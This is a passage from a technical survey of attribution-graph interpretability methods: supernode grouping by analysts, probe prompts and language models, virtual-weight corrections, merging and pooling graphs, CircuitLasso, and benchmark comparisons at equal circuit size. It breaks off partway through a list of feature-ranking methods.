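Here i runs over the nodes in t and j over the nodes in s. A′(i, j) is the weight of the edge from j to i, most naturally read as a share of node i's total input. The factor x(i), which Ameisen and colleagues write as "frac_external", is the fraction of node i's input that comes from outside its own supernode.

Suppose a "say DAG" supernode has three members. The first gets 60 percent of its input from the "say DA_" supernode and the second gets 40 percent, and both get the rest from other supernodes. The third gets all its input from the first, so its x is 0. The edge from "say DA_" is then (0.6 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.5. A plain average would give 0.33 because it would also count the third member, which only repeats what the first has already received.

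The inner sum adds up the source's members instead of averaging them, so a supernode with more features tends to have stronger outgoing edges. In the acronym graph, "say D_" has six features and "say _A" has one. An arrow's strength therefore depends partly on which features the analyst grouped together.

### How much of the diagram comes from the analyst

Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features by their decoder vectors (the directions in which they write to the model) and by their edges in the graph, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. They call manual grouping somewhat subjective and leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams account for.

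A diagram made this way may be clear mainly because of the analyst's choices. The analyst knows the prompt and the answer, picks a few dozen features out of hundreds, decides which shared property counts, and writes the labels. These labels can be wrong even in an easy case like addition. Ameisen and colleagues found numerous mistakes in labels based on example texts alone when they plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 problems with operands from 0 to 99. For instance, they had labeled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as a feature for sums that end in 5. Features related to refusing a request can't be checked this way because there is no complete set of inputs to test them on.

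The researchers defend their groupings mainly by testing the supernodes in the original model. They multiply the activation of every feature in a supernode by −1, hold the attention patterns fixed, and measure the effect on the other supernodes and the output. In the acronym graph, suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as expected from the diagram. For the Michael Jordan prompt, suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" supernode or the "sport" supernode had a large effect on "basketball" but a smaller effect on the other of the two. This fits a diagram in which the two supernodes contribute in parallel.

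In the addition experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=" with 95, and the diagram has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the last-digit pathway weakened, the size pathway stayed mostly intact, and the answer became 98. They advise against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits. An answer of 98 would fit the model adding 9 to itself to get the last digit, but the same reasoning predicts 92 when the features for 9 are suppressed, and the model answered 91.

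These experiments are good evidence that a supernode as a whole has roughly the effect shown in the diagram, but weaker evidence that it contains the right features. If only one of six features caused the effect, suppressing all six would give the same result, and the experiment wouldn't reveal a seventh feature that the analyst had left out. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Supernodes needed different strengths too. Suppressing "say _A" at −1 had only a minor effect on the output, while suppressing it at −5 had a clear effect. Because the layers and strengths can be adjusted this much, a fair test should also include groups of features that nobody selected for their meaning.

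### Grouping by responses to probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran such controls. Their paper revises the November 2025 preprint on probe prompting, which replaces the analyst's judgement with fixed rules. The method works as follows:

1. Keep the features that account for 95 percent of the influence in the graph.
2. Have a language model list the main concepts in the prompt and write four or five probe prompts about them, with similar wording. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one probe is "The capital city of Texas is Austin".
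3. Record each feature's activation on every token of every probe.
4. Assign the feature a role according to where its activation peaks and how concentrated it is.
5. Name the feature after a word, and merge features that have the same role and name. Features whose role or name is inconsistent across probes stay ungrouped.

The rules for step 4 apply in the order below, and the first match determines the role. Function words are words such as "is", "the" and "of".

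| Role | Rule | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|
| Single word | Peaks on the same token in at least 80 percent of probes and has no other peak token | Texas |
| Output | Peaks much more strongly on function words than on content words, in layer 7 or later | Say (Austin) |
| Relationship | Activation spread over much of the probe | (containing) related |
| Concept | Most other features, including those that peak on several related content words | Hopper |

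A single prompt can give the wrong idea of a feature's role. On the Dallas prompt, one feature in layer 20 is active on "is" and could be mistaken for a detector of that word. Across the probes, it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", and it activates most strongly on "the" just before "capital". The program searches up to seven tokens away for the nearest content word and names the feature "Say (capital)".

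On the Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human-made version on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five supernodes and scores 0.70 and 0.30. This comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the grouping, because Neuronpedia's scores depend on which features are grouped but not on how they are divided among supernodes, so putting all 458 features into one supernode would give the same scores.

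In the 2025 version, which covered five prompts, leaving out the ungrouped features lowered the average replacement score from 0.70 to 0.54 and the completeness score from 0.90 to 0.83. That version also compared its rule-based groups with clusters based on activation similarity or on layer and influence. Features within the rule-based groups peaked more consistently on the same token, but the rules sort features partly by peak token, so this test favoured them.

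### Entity swaps as a test of the labels

A better test is whether the labels predict what happens when someone changes the features. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features grouped under one entity and amplified those grouped under another. For a prompt about Fort Wayne, suppressing the Indiana features and amplifying the Minnesota ones changed the model's answer from "Indianapolis" to "St", the start of "St Paul". A swap counts as a success if the generated text contains the first piece of the target answer.

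They compared these swaps with two controls. One used random features from outside the relevant supernodes, with the same number in each layer. The other used the most influential features in the graph, up to the same total influence, whatever their labels.

| Task | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a US state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
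| Author of a book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The figures for labelled groups overstate their success because they use the best of seven combinations of groups for each pair, with the strength also tuned. The random control got only three attempts per pair, also with tuning. At the standard strength and with all the groups for an entity included, the success rate for state capitals was about 31 percent, against 0.2 percent for random features, a gap too large for the tuning to explain. For books, the same fixed setting succeeded on only about 6 percent of pairs. Changing only the groups for the book and the author, and not those for the character named in the prompt, raised this to 66.7 percent. Birardi and Paulo explain that the character features represent the model's input, while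 the others represent the output it should produce.

In three of the four tasks, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, although they rarely led to the intended new answer. A drop in the probability of the right answer is therefore weak evidence that a supernode is well chosen, including in the experiments of Ameisen and colleagues. Selective effects, such as weakening the model's prediction of a sum's last digit but not of its size, are stronger evidence.

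Human-made feature groups were available only for the Dallas graph. Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answers for the other 49 states to "Austin" by amplifying either their automatic Dallas groups or the human-made ones. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human-made groups for 38. But the human-made groups required amplifying an average of only 4 features per attempt, compared with 96.5 for the automatic groups, so a reader would have far less to inspect. Features chosen by influence alone succeeded for at most 6 states. Shuffling the labels on the human-made groups produced no successes. A weaker intervention may explain part of that drop, because the features amplified under the shuffled labels had less than a third as much influence.

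Some labels were wrong or too broad. Amplifying the Kansas group produced "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, the features labelled as the company led the model to name a product, the Rift, instead of the founder. The rules depend on a list of English function words, and they failed on a French prompt until the researchers added French ones.

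The four roles are also a simplification. Clustering algorithms run on the same measurements selected 8 to 13 groups. But shifting any of the main cut-offs by 10 percent changed the role of at most 1.5 percent of features, so the results probably don't depend on the exact cut-offs.

The groups also let researchers compare graphs for two entities. In the 2025 version, about 64 percent of features carried over between prompts that differed only in the entity, such as Dallas and Oakland. The overlap was about 80 to 92 percent in early layers and 0 to 50 percent in late ones. This pattern makes sense because the prompts share almost every word but need different answers. The 2025 version didn't test paraphrases, so the features that carried over might largely represent the shared wording rather than the reasoning.

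### Grouping by a language model

Patel and colleagues dropped the hand-written rules and gave the job to GPT-5 mini. By their account, annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours. Their program first describes each feature, using five texts that activate it and the output tokens it most promotes and suppresses. It then groups the descriptions in three passes:

1. GPT-5 mini reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, along with the prompt and the three most likely next tokens, and proposes named supernodes.
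2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50. It can add each one to an existing supernode, leave it ungrouped or, rarely, start a new supernode.
3. It reviews the result, drops irrelevant supernodes, merges equivalent ones and moves misplaced features.

The instructions tell the model to judge similarity relative to the prompt. For the Dallas question, features for neighbouring southern states might share one supernode while those for Texas have their own. The three "Digital" features were grouped in one box on the same principle.

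Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 human-annotated graphs for Gemma-2-2B. A language model wrote a short description of each supernode, and two tests measured how informative the description was. In the feature test, a model had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the supernode. In the text test, it had to find the five texts out of ten that activate the supernode's features.

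| Grouping | Feature test | Text test | Features grouped | Supernodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | | |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | | |

The human and automatic groups are about equal on the text test, which is the fairer comparison. The feature test favours the automatic groups because it uses the same kind of feature descriptions that GPT-5 mini sorted. A person who grouped features by their edges would lose points if the descriptions differed. The supernode with the "synergy" feature might do badly on this test, even though Ameisen and colleagues had a good reason for including that feature.

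Neither test measures whether a supernode plays the role its label describes. The evidence that it does comes from the 100 questions about capitals, where suppressing the supernode for the intermediate state or country made the correct answer less likely. In two of the three graphs where the program found no such supernode, the relevant features had survived pruning, so the mistake came from the grouping, not the pruning threshold.

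The method did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier work had found. Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, depends on separate features for sums near 92 and sums ending in 5, and a label such as "numbers" would hide that distinction. The program also ignores each feature's layer, token position and edges. If a feature supports the answer at one position and opposes it at another, both instances get the same description, and GPT-5 mini would have no basis for separating them.

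Automated grouping makes it practical to search through more graphs than people could annotate by hand. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 short Wikipedia passages, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were, reviewed the top 10 themselves, and found two worth presenting. One was for "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma-2-2B continues with "Fork". Several supernodes related to rivers, although the passage doesn't mention water, and when allowed to continue, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead. However, the river features might be active simply because "North Fork" is a common river name. Suppressing them would show whether the continuation depends on them.

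## Combining graphs from many prompts (2025–2026)

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, so researchers have to combine many graphs to describe how a model performs a task in general. Keeping only the features that recur fails when the model uses different features for the same role on different prompts, as Ameisen and colleagues found with their twelve "during" prompts. A rule that kept only the features active on every prompt would delete the features that promote "during", even though that role is the most obvious thing the twelve graphs share.

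Averaging has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose four features play the same role, each with an influence of 0.20 on a different three of the twelve prompts and none on the rest. Each then averages 0.05, so a feature for some general property of the text, with an influence of 0.06 on every prompt, would rank above all four. Grouping the four into one supernode before averaging would give it an average influence of 0.20, but someone would have to recognise across twelve graphs that they belong together. Ameisen and colleagues describe manual grouping as labour-intensive and likely to lose information, and say that split features make it difficult to study how well a mechanism generalises across prompts.

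A general feature can also have gaps because of feature absorption, in which a more specific feature takes over some of the cases the general one should cover. The result might be a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". This feature would be missing from the graph for a prompt about New York, even if the model handled New York like any other city. Ameisen and colleagues expect a solution to need dictionaries in which general and specific features coexist.

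### Reading connections from the weights

Some of the connections between transcoder features are the same on every prompt, so researchers can read them from the weights without merging any graphs. Ameisen and colleagues call these connections virtual weights. For a source feature s and a later target feature t in a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight is

V(s→t) = (Σ_ℓ d(s, ℓ)) · e(t)

Here d(s, ℓ) is the vector that s adds to the MLP output of layer ℓ per unit of its activation, and the sum runs from the layer of s to the last layer before t. The vector e(t) determines how strongly t responds to the residual stream. Multiplying V(s→t) by the activation of s gives the part of the attribution edge that stays at one token position. The rest of the edge passes through attention and depends on the prompt's attention pattern.

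The main difficulty is interference. Millions of features write to and read from the same residual stream, so they are all connected to some degree. Two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active together, in which case the weight has no effect on what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues plotted the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games in their 18-layer model, and many of them were connections to features with no clear relation to games.

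They tried two corrections, both based on how often features are active together. Expected residual attribution (ERA) multiplies the virtual weight by the source's average activation, counting only tokens on which the target is active:

ERA(s→t) = V(s→t) · E[a(s) · 1(a(t) > 0)]

E is an average over many tokens, a is a feature's activation, and 1(a(t) > 0) is 1 when the target t is active and 0 otherwise. The result is similar to building an attribution graph at every token and averaging the edge from s to t, without the part that goes through attention.

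ERA gives weak and strong activations of the target equal importance, but features often respond weakly to things unrelated to their main meaning. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) therefore weights each token by the target's activation:

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) · E[a(s) · a(t)] / E[a(t)]

In an invented sample of 1,000 tokens, suppose the target has an activation of 8 on five tokens, 0.5 on five others and 0 on the rest. Five source features could then score as follows:

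| Source | Virtual weight | Activation where the target is at 8 | Activation where the target is at 0.5 | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.88 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.05 | 40 | 40 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B have the same ERA, but TWERA ranks A far higher because A is active where the target is strongly active. D has a large positive weight but is never active together with the target, so both corrections rightly remove it.

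On the game feature, TWERA kept the most sensible connections from the original ranking, such as one to a feature for ultimate frisbee, and removed many unrelated ones, so many more of the top connections made sense. But Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights received a high TWERA. This can happen when a feature is very active, which is why C scores higher than A with a tenth of the weight. TWERA therefore reorders genuine connections as well as removing accidental ones, and a high score may mostly reflect two features that tend to occur together.

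Inhibition is harder to handle. If E suppresses the target so well that the two are never active together, E scores zero, just as D does, so co-activation can't distinguish a perfect inhibitor from an accidental connection. A global graph could therefore omit the known-name features that suppress Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for declining to answer. A weaker inhibitor would still get a negative score, but the score would count only the tokens where suppression failed.

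Both corrections also miss influence between tokens. In the acronym example, the features on "Digital" affect later features through attention, so neither ERA nor TWERA would include this effect. Researchers could calculate a separate set of weights for each attention head, but they would still need to know when each head attends to which token. Ameisen and colleagues add that these weights would leave out paths through several heads in succession.

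The researchers found most global connections hard to understand, with some exceptions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for harmful requests receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm. A graph for one request would normally show only the kinds of harm mentioned in it, so without the global weights, the researchers would have had to combine graphs from many prompts to see all these connections.

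### Restricting the graph to addition

Interference is easier to avoid when the task involves only a small part of the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues returned to the 10,000 addition problems they had used to check their feature labels for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They kept the features active on at least 10 of these prompts and examined the virtual weights between them. Most edges in the resulting graph made sense.

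A cut-off of ten prompts in 10,000 is very low. A feature for one particular first number, such as 36, would be active on 100 of the prompts, and so would a feature for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9. The cut-off therefore removes only features that respond to a handful of problems. If the researchers had required a feature to be active on most prompts, they would probably have kept features for general facts, such as that the prompt is about arithmetic, and lost most of the features involved in the calculation. For families of related prompts, they suggest ignoring the features that are active on every prompt.

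The combined graph has the same overall structure as the graph for 36+59, but it covers other numbers too. Some features detect a particular number in the problem and feed what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, which respond to combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These feed features for properties of the sum. For example, a feature for sums ending in 5 gets input from the lookup-table features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. The graph for a single problem would include only the combination that applies to it.

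The arithmetic of a transcoder feature explains why the lookup step is necessary. The feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Let f(x, y) be this total, measured from the activation threshold, for a feature that reads the numbers x and y directly. Each number contributes separately, so

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" adds one contribution from each number and is active when the total is positive. Its totals for 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same amount as its totals for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs of problems have the same numbers in the same positions. If the feature is active on 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, whose sums aren't 5. So the model can't get from the separate numbers to a general feature for their sum in one step, which is a reason to expect lookup features on addition problems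 in general, not only on the one the researchers first traced.

The addition graph is still too large to read as a diagram. For the smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues published an interactive version with 2,931 features, which readers can explore one neighbourhood at a time. The graph contains only the direct residual paths, so it doesn't show how attention moves the two numbers to the place where the model adds them.

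Addition was easier to treat this way than most tasks would be, because its prompts differed only in the numbers. Sentences that should continue with "during", for example, have no such common form.

### Merging positions before comparing graphs

Differently worded prompts don't line up token by token, so researchers have to merge each feature's nodes across positions within a graph before they can match nodes between graphs. *DifFRACT* does this for the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], which processes an image as 1,024 patches and the text prompt as 512 token positions. Image and text positions have separate MLPs but share attention. Each graph explains the input to one target feature at one position and one image-generation step.

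If A(s, p) is the effect of feature s at position p on the target, the merged edge is

A(s) = Σ_p A(s, p)

The effects keep their signs, so +0.30 at one position and −0.28 at another add up to 0.02. The 2024 sum-and-mean rule allowed the same cancellation. *DifFRACT* merges error nodes within each layer, separately for text and image, and merges the input nodes into one for text and one for the image.

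The program merges positions after building the graph, and this order matters because the program can't trace every node. Like the adaptive method for long prompts, it explores the nodes with the highest estimated influence first, here up to a limit of 1,000 backward passes. If it merged positions first, a feature whose effects at different positions cancelled exactly would have an edge of zero, so the program would never add the feature to the graph or trace its causes. While the positions are still separate, the program can find both effects and trace what produced them. The later merge can still remove the direct edge, but the feature may stay in the graph through edges to other nodes where its effects don't cancel.

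Merging doesn't change the total of the edges into the target. *DifFRACT* checks its graphs by comparing this total with the target's actual input, leaving out a constant. This check can't detect cancellation, because +0.30 and −0.28 add up to +0.02 whether or not they are merged. The paper says that cancellation did not appear to be the main limitation for the features it studied, but it doesn't report how often cancellation occurred. There may be fairly few opportunities for it, because a merged edge in the image graphs combines only about five positions on average.

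A merged node also doesn't record where its feature was active. *DifFRACT* illustrates this with the prompt "A red house on the left and a blue car on the right" and a second prompt that swaps the two objects. The target is a feature for red regions of the image. For the first prompt, the pruned graph contains three features related to "left" and none of the three related to "right". For the second, the reverse is true. The merged nodes show that spatial location is involved, but not which words in the prompt activate these features.

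To restore this information, *DifFRACT* stores a map of each feature's activation at every position. The maps show that the "left" features are active on "red house on the left" and the "right" features on "red house on the right". The location in the graph is therefore the red object's, even though both prompts contain both words. The maps help people read the graph, but pruning doesn't use them. They can't be used to undo a cancellation, because they record where a feature was active, not where it helped or hurt the target.

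The median graph sizes, over 51 image targets and 35 text targets, were:

| Stage | Nodes, image targets | Nodes, text targets | Edges, image targets | Edges, text targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before merging | 10,356 | 4,092 | 1,442,714 | 1,302,581 |
| After merging | 900 | 1,010 | 272,805 | 421,750 |
| After pruning | 310 | 493 | 16,297 | 61,240 |

Merging reduces the node count from about 10,000 to 900, mostly by combining error and input nodes, which exist at many positions. Features merge only if the program has traced the same feature at more than one position, so the reduction doesn't mean that each feature had eleven copies.

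*DifFRACT* prunes with the usual thresholds of 80 percent for nodes and 98 percent for edges, but applies them separately to the text and image parts, because a single ranking could remove one part almost completely from some layers. It never prunes error nodes. The graphs for text targets are larger because influence is spread more evenly over text features, so it takes more of them to reach 80 percent.

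On the paper's check, pruning raised the average gap between the edge total and the target's actual input from 7.9 to 12.4 percent for image targets and from 5.1 to 9.1 percent for text targets. The pruned image graphs explain less than these figures suggest, because features account for only 46 percent of the target's input on average and error nodes for another 30 percent. For text targets, features account for 84 percent.

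### Pooling over rephrasings of a fact

Once positions are merged, a feature can have one score per prompt, and those scores must then be combined. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) proposes a rule for combining them across rephrasings of the same fact. The method edits the MLP weights of Gemma-2-2B to change a fact, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. It builds an attribution graph before and after the edit with the same CLT, and scores each node by how much its activation and its influence on the answer change.

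The rule for combining prompts has four steps:

1. Add up a feature's scores over all token positions in each prompt.
2. Divide by the median score for that prompt.
3. Discard the feature if its activation rises on some prompts and falls on others.
4. Combine the remaining scores with a power mean.

If x₁ to x_m are a feature's scores on m prompts, the power mean with exponent ρ is

M_ρ = ((x₁^ρ + … + x_m^ρ) / m)^(1/ρ)

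An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary mean. Friedman and Song use 1/2 for a score they call breadth, which rewards features that recur across phrasings, and 2 for a score they call peak, which rewards features that change strongly on any one phrasing. Two features with the same ordinary mean can then rank very differently:

| Scores on four prompts | Ordinary mean | Breadth (ρ = 1/2) | Peak (ρ = 2) |
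|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |

For the second feature, breadth is (√4 / 4)² = 0.25 and peak is √(16 / 4) = 2.

The choice of exponent determines how a feature with a large effect on one prompt ranks against a feature with a small effect on every prompt. An ordinary mean also fixes this ranking, but only implicitly. Peak would help with the feature from the earlier pooling example that has an effect of 0.5 on one prompt in ten. Its ordinary mean is 0.05, below the threshold of 0.1, but its power mean with an exponent of 2 is about 0.16.

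Breadth makes the problem of split features worse. Suppose the model represents the new location of the Eiffel Tower with four features, each of which scores 4 on a different one of four phrasings and 0 on the other three. Each feature has a breadth of only 0.25. Adding up the feature scores within a supernode before taking the power mean would give the group a breadth of 4, so the order of grouping and pooling can change the result by a factor of 16.

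Step 3 has a drawback too. The scores are unsigned, so without this step a feature that rises on half the phrasings and falls on the other half could rank near the top. Discarding such a feature removes noise if the changes are accidental. But if the feature really plays opposite roles in two phrasings, the combined list will omit it, however large its effects.

Friedman and Song released this pooling rule with their software but did not evaluate it. Their experiments test how well the method selects nodes on individual prompts, which matters for pooling because errors in the per-prompt scores carry over to the pooled result.

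Listing every feature that appeared or disappeared after an edit selected too many features. Over 500 edits, features that appeared made up an average of 94.4 percent of the post-edit graph, and features that disappeared made up an average of 27.2 percent of the pre-edit graph. To filter out incidental changes, Friedman and Song measured how much activations changed on prompts about other subjects, whose answers the edit should not have affected. Keeping only nodes whose activations changed by more than the 99th percentile of those changes reduced the shares to 14.0 and 3.2 percent.

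They then took the top 5 percent of the nodes linked to the new answer and activated them in the unedited model, over 24 edits. Without the filter, this raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of nodes chosen by ordinary influence in the edited model's graph. For suppressing the old answer, the two rankings worked about equally well without the filter, but with it, ordinary influence lowered the old answer's score by 35.3, compared with 24.8 for the other ranking. Comparing two graphs therefore helps to find features that produce a new answer, but there is little sign that it finds the features behind an existing answer better than a single graph does.

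Some features recurred for reasons unrelated to the facts. Among the top features for 25 edits, one that responds to mentions of Paris landmarks appeared in four, all involving France. Another appeared in 12 unrelated edits and had no recognisable meaning. It was active on the name of the edited subject, in the layers that the editing method changes, so Friedman and Song suspect that it reflects the editing process. Such a feature would plausibly appear on every rephrasing of an edited fact and so score highly on breadth. Comparing its frequency across unrelated facts, as their software does, would detect it better than adding more rephrasings.

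### Learning one graph by regression

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which builds a graph from a whole dataset without first building graphs for individual prompts. It records feature activations across the dataset and looks for features in one layer that predict features in a later one. It uses one value per feature from each prompt, so the graph has no token positions.

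Let Z_i and Z_j hold the activations of the SAE features at an earlier layer i and a later layer j, with a column for each prompt. The edge weights A are those that minimise

‖Z_j − AᵀZ_i‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The first term is the squared error in predicting the later features from the earlier ones. The second penalizes the total absolute size of the weights, which sets many weak ones exactly to zero. This technique is called the lasso. A higher λ leaves fewer edges, so it acts like a pruning threshold, except that the optimization selects all the edges into a feature jointly instead of scoring them one at a time. The order of the layers, not the data, determines the direction of each edge.

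Yin and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 small, using 8,551 sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They fitted one more regression from the last layer's features to the label, which gives each feature a weight w for the whole dataset. Ranking features by |w| gives one circuit for the task. To explain the decision on a single sentence, they ranked features by |w| · |z|, where z is the feature's activation on that sentence. A feature with a large weight can therefore be prominent in the dataset-level graph but irrelevant to a sentence on which it is inactive.

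The regression can pick up some relationships that ERA and TWERA miss. Any consistent relationship between two features, including one that runs through attention, can produce an edge. In principle, the regression can also detect inhibition, because it includes the prompts on which the target is inactive. If the target is usually active except when another feature is active, that feature can get a negative weight.

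An edge found by the regression need not be causal. In the circuit for grammaticality, a feature for words ending in "-self" is linked to an earlier feature for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues consider this a spurious correlation, probably caused by sentences that contain both. Virtual weights have the opposite weakness, since they can connect features that never occur together. An edge supported by both methods would be more convincing than one supported by a single method, but confirming it would still require an intervention.

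The penalty can also remove rare mechanisms, because an edge that improves the prediction on only a few sentences reduces the total error very little. A lasso tends to keep only one of several closely correlated predictors, so several features with the same role might appear as one. This makes the graph easier to read but hides the other features from anyone who wants to intervene on them.

On small transformers with known circuits, CircuitLasso was about as accurate as established methods and faster. These tests used the models' own components instead of SAE features. Over 17 tasks, CircuitLasso's graphs differed from the correct ones by an average of 3.16 edges, and its average running time was 16.3 seconds. Edge attribution patching averaged 3.61 edges and 33.7 seconds, and a version with integrated gradients averaged 2.98 edges and 49.1 seconds. Missing edges made up 81 percent of CircuitLasso's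 errors.

For SAE features, Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed gender cues from a profession classifier. On Gemma-2-9B, selecting features took 107 seconds with CircuitLasso and 908 with SHIFT, excluding the time people spent interpreting them. Accuracy on profession was 81.5 percent with CircuitLasso and 77.1 percent with SHIFT. Retraining the classifier raised these figures to 96.9 and 96.0 percent. But this experiment ranked features in a single layer by their weight on the answer and used no edges between features. It therefore supports CircuitLasso as a fast way to choose nodes, but the evidence for its edges comes from the tests with known circuits and the ablations with the grammaticality data.

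When the researchers ablated nodes, the circuits matched SHIFT's faithfulness and completeness. In separate edge ablations, they found that a small subset of edges and their attached features governed the predictions. To make the published diagram, they started from four interpretable last-layer features and traced back through influential parents. They chose these parents for readability, without a fixed threshold or limit on the number of features, so the diagram is not simply the output of the regression.

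## Comparing ways of choosing features at equal circuit size (2025–2026)

A circuit usually becomes more faithful as it grows, so a researcher can improve almost any method's score by loosening the threshold for keeping nodes. If one method reaches a faithfulness of 0.6 with 100 nodes and another reaches 0.7 with 300, the difference might come entirely from the extra 200 nodes. A fair comparison uses the same number of nodes for both methods, or measures both at many sizes. Measuring at many sizes is safer, because the method that finds the best 50 nodes won't necessarily find the best 500.

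### One score for a whole range of sizes

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, reduced each method's results at many sizes to two numbers. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that a method builds from a share k of the model's edges. The scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. It rewards methods that find components that help the model give the right answer. CPR can exceed 1 because faithfulness can, and the best CPR for indirect objects in Gemma-2-2B was 3.20. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, and lower is better. CMD rewards circuits that behave like the full model, including its mistakes.

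MIB's circuits consist of attention heads, MLPs and single dimensions of the model's own vectors, not SAE or transcoder features. SAE features appear only in a separate test of how well researchers can locate a known concept inside one vector, where they did no better than single dimensions. The circuit results are relevant here because researchers use many of the same methods to rank features.

The best method overall was a form of integrated gradients that moves the model's input, not its internal activations, from an altered prompt's values to the original's. Exact measurement did not always beat estimates. On the indirect-object task with Qwen-2.5 0.5B, replacing each edge in turn and rerunning the model gave a CMD of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for the gradient method and 0.72 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for the exact method because it is slow, which may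 explain part of the gap. They also point out that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together.

The integrated scores barely reflect the faithfulness of circuits small enough to read. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the edges, and join the points with straight lines. Half of the area then lies between 50 and 100 percent of the edges, and less than 1 percent of the area lies below 1 percent of the edges, which is more than 300 edges in GPT-2 Small. A method whose circuits had zero faithfulness at up to 1 percent of the edges and full faithfulness from 2 percent upwards would still have an excellent CMD of about 0.014.

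*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components that oppose the answer. Suppose ten components add 0.3 each and one subtracts 2, for a total of 1. A method that correctly ranks the negative component first starts with a faithfulness of −2, which is 3 away from the ideal of 1. A method that overlooks it and starts with a positive component has a faithfulness of 0.3, which is 0.7 away.

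### Features and neurons at the same size

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares feature circuits with neuron circuits over a range of sizes in Llama 3.1 8B, using the agreement sentences from Marks and colleagues. With integrated gradients as the ranking method, SAE features gave somewhat smaller circuits than MLP neurons. Ranking with relevance patching (RelP) instead closed the gap, and about 200 neurons were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

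Like attribution patching, RelP multiplies the change in a node's value by a slope:

RelP(v) = (v_clean − v_patch) · ∂m(M′)/∂v

RelP instead takes the slope from a simplified model, M′, which freezes attention patterns, normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of the activation function. Attribution graphs also freeze the first two. Where the model multiplies two signals, RelP halves the gradient so the total attribution stays the same from layer to layer. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten in this experiment. The final test of the circuit still uses the original model.

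RelP improved results a good deal for neurons, only slightly for SAE features for MLP outputs, and not at all for SAE features for the residual stream. So a test that ranks two kinds of unit with the same method can favour the kind that the method suits better.

Which units do better also depends on the outcome measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared attribution graphs with equal numbers of active units per token. At 10 to 100 units, one family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, while another did not. But replacement models using neurons with a small trained correction matched the original model's output probabilities more closely than those using transcoders.

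### Ranking transcoder features on a fixed budget

In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) compared ways of choosing a fixed number of features. They used existing cross-layer transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, with about 524,000 and 426,000 features respectively. On each prompt they kept the top K nodes, counting the same feature at different token positions as separate nodes.

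They compared five rankings:

- **Activation:** the size of the feature's activation on the prompt.
- **Direct ablation:** the measured effect of replacing one feature at a time.
- **Feature attribution patching (FAP):** a gradient estimate of that effect.
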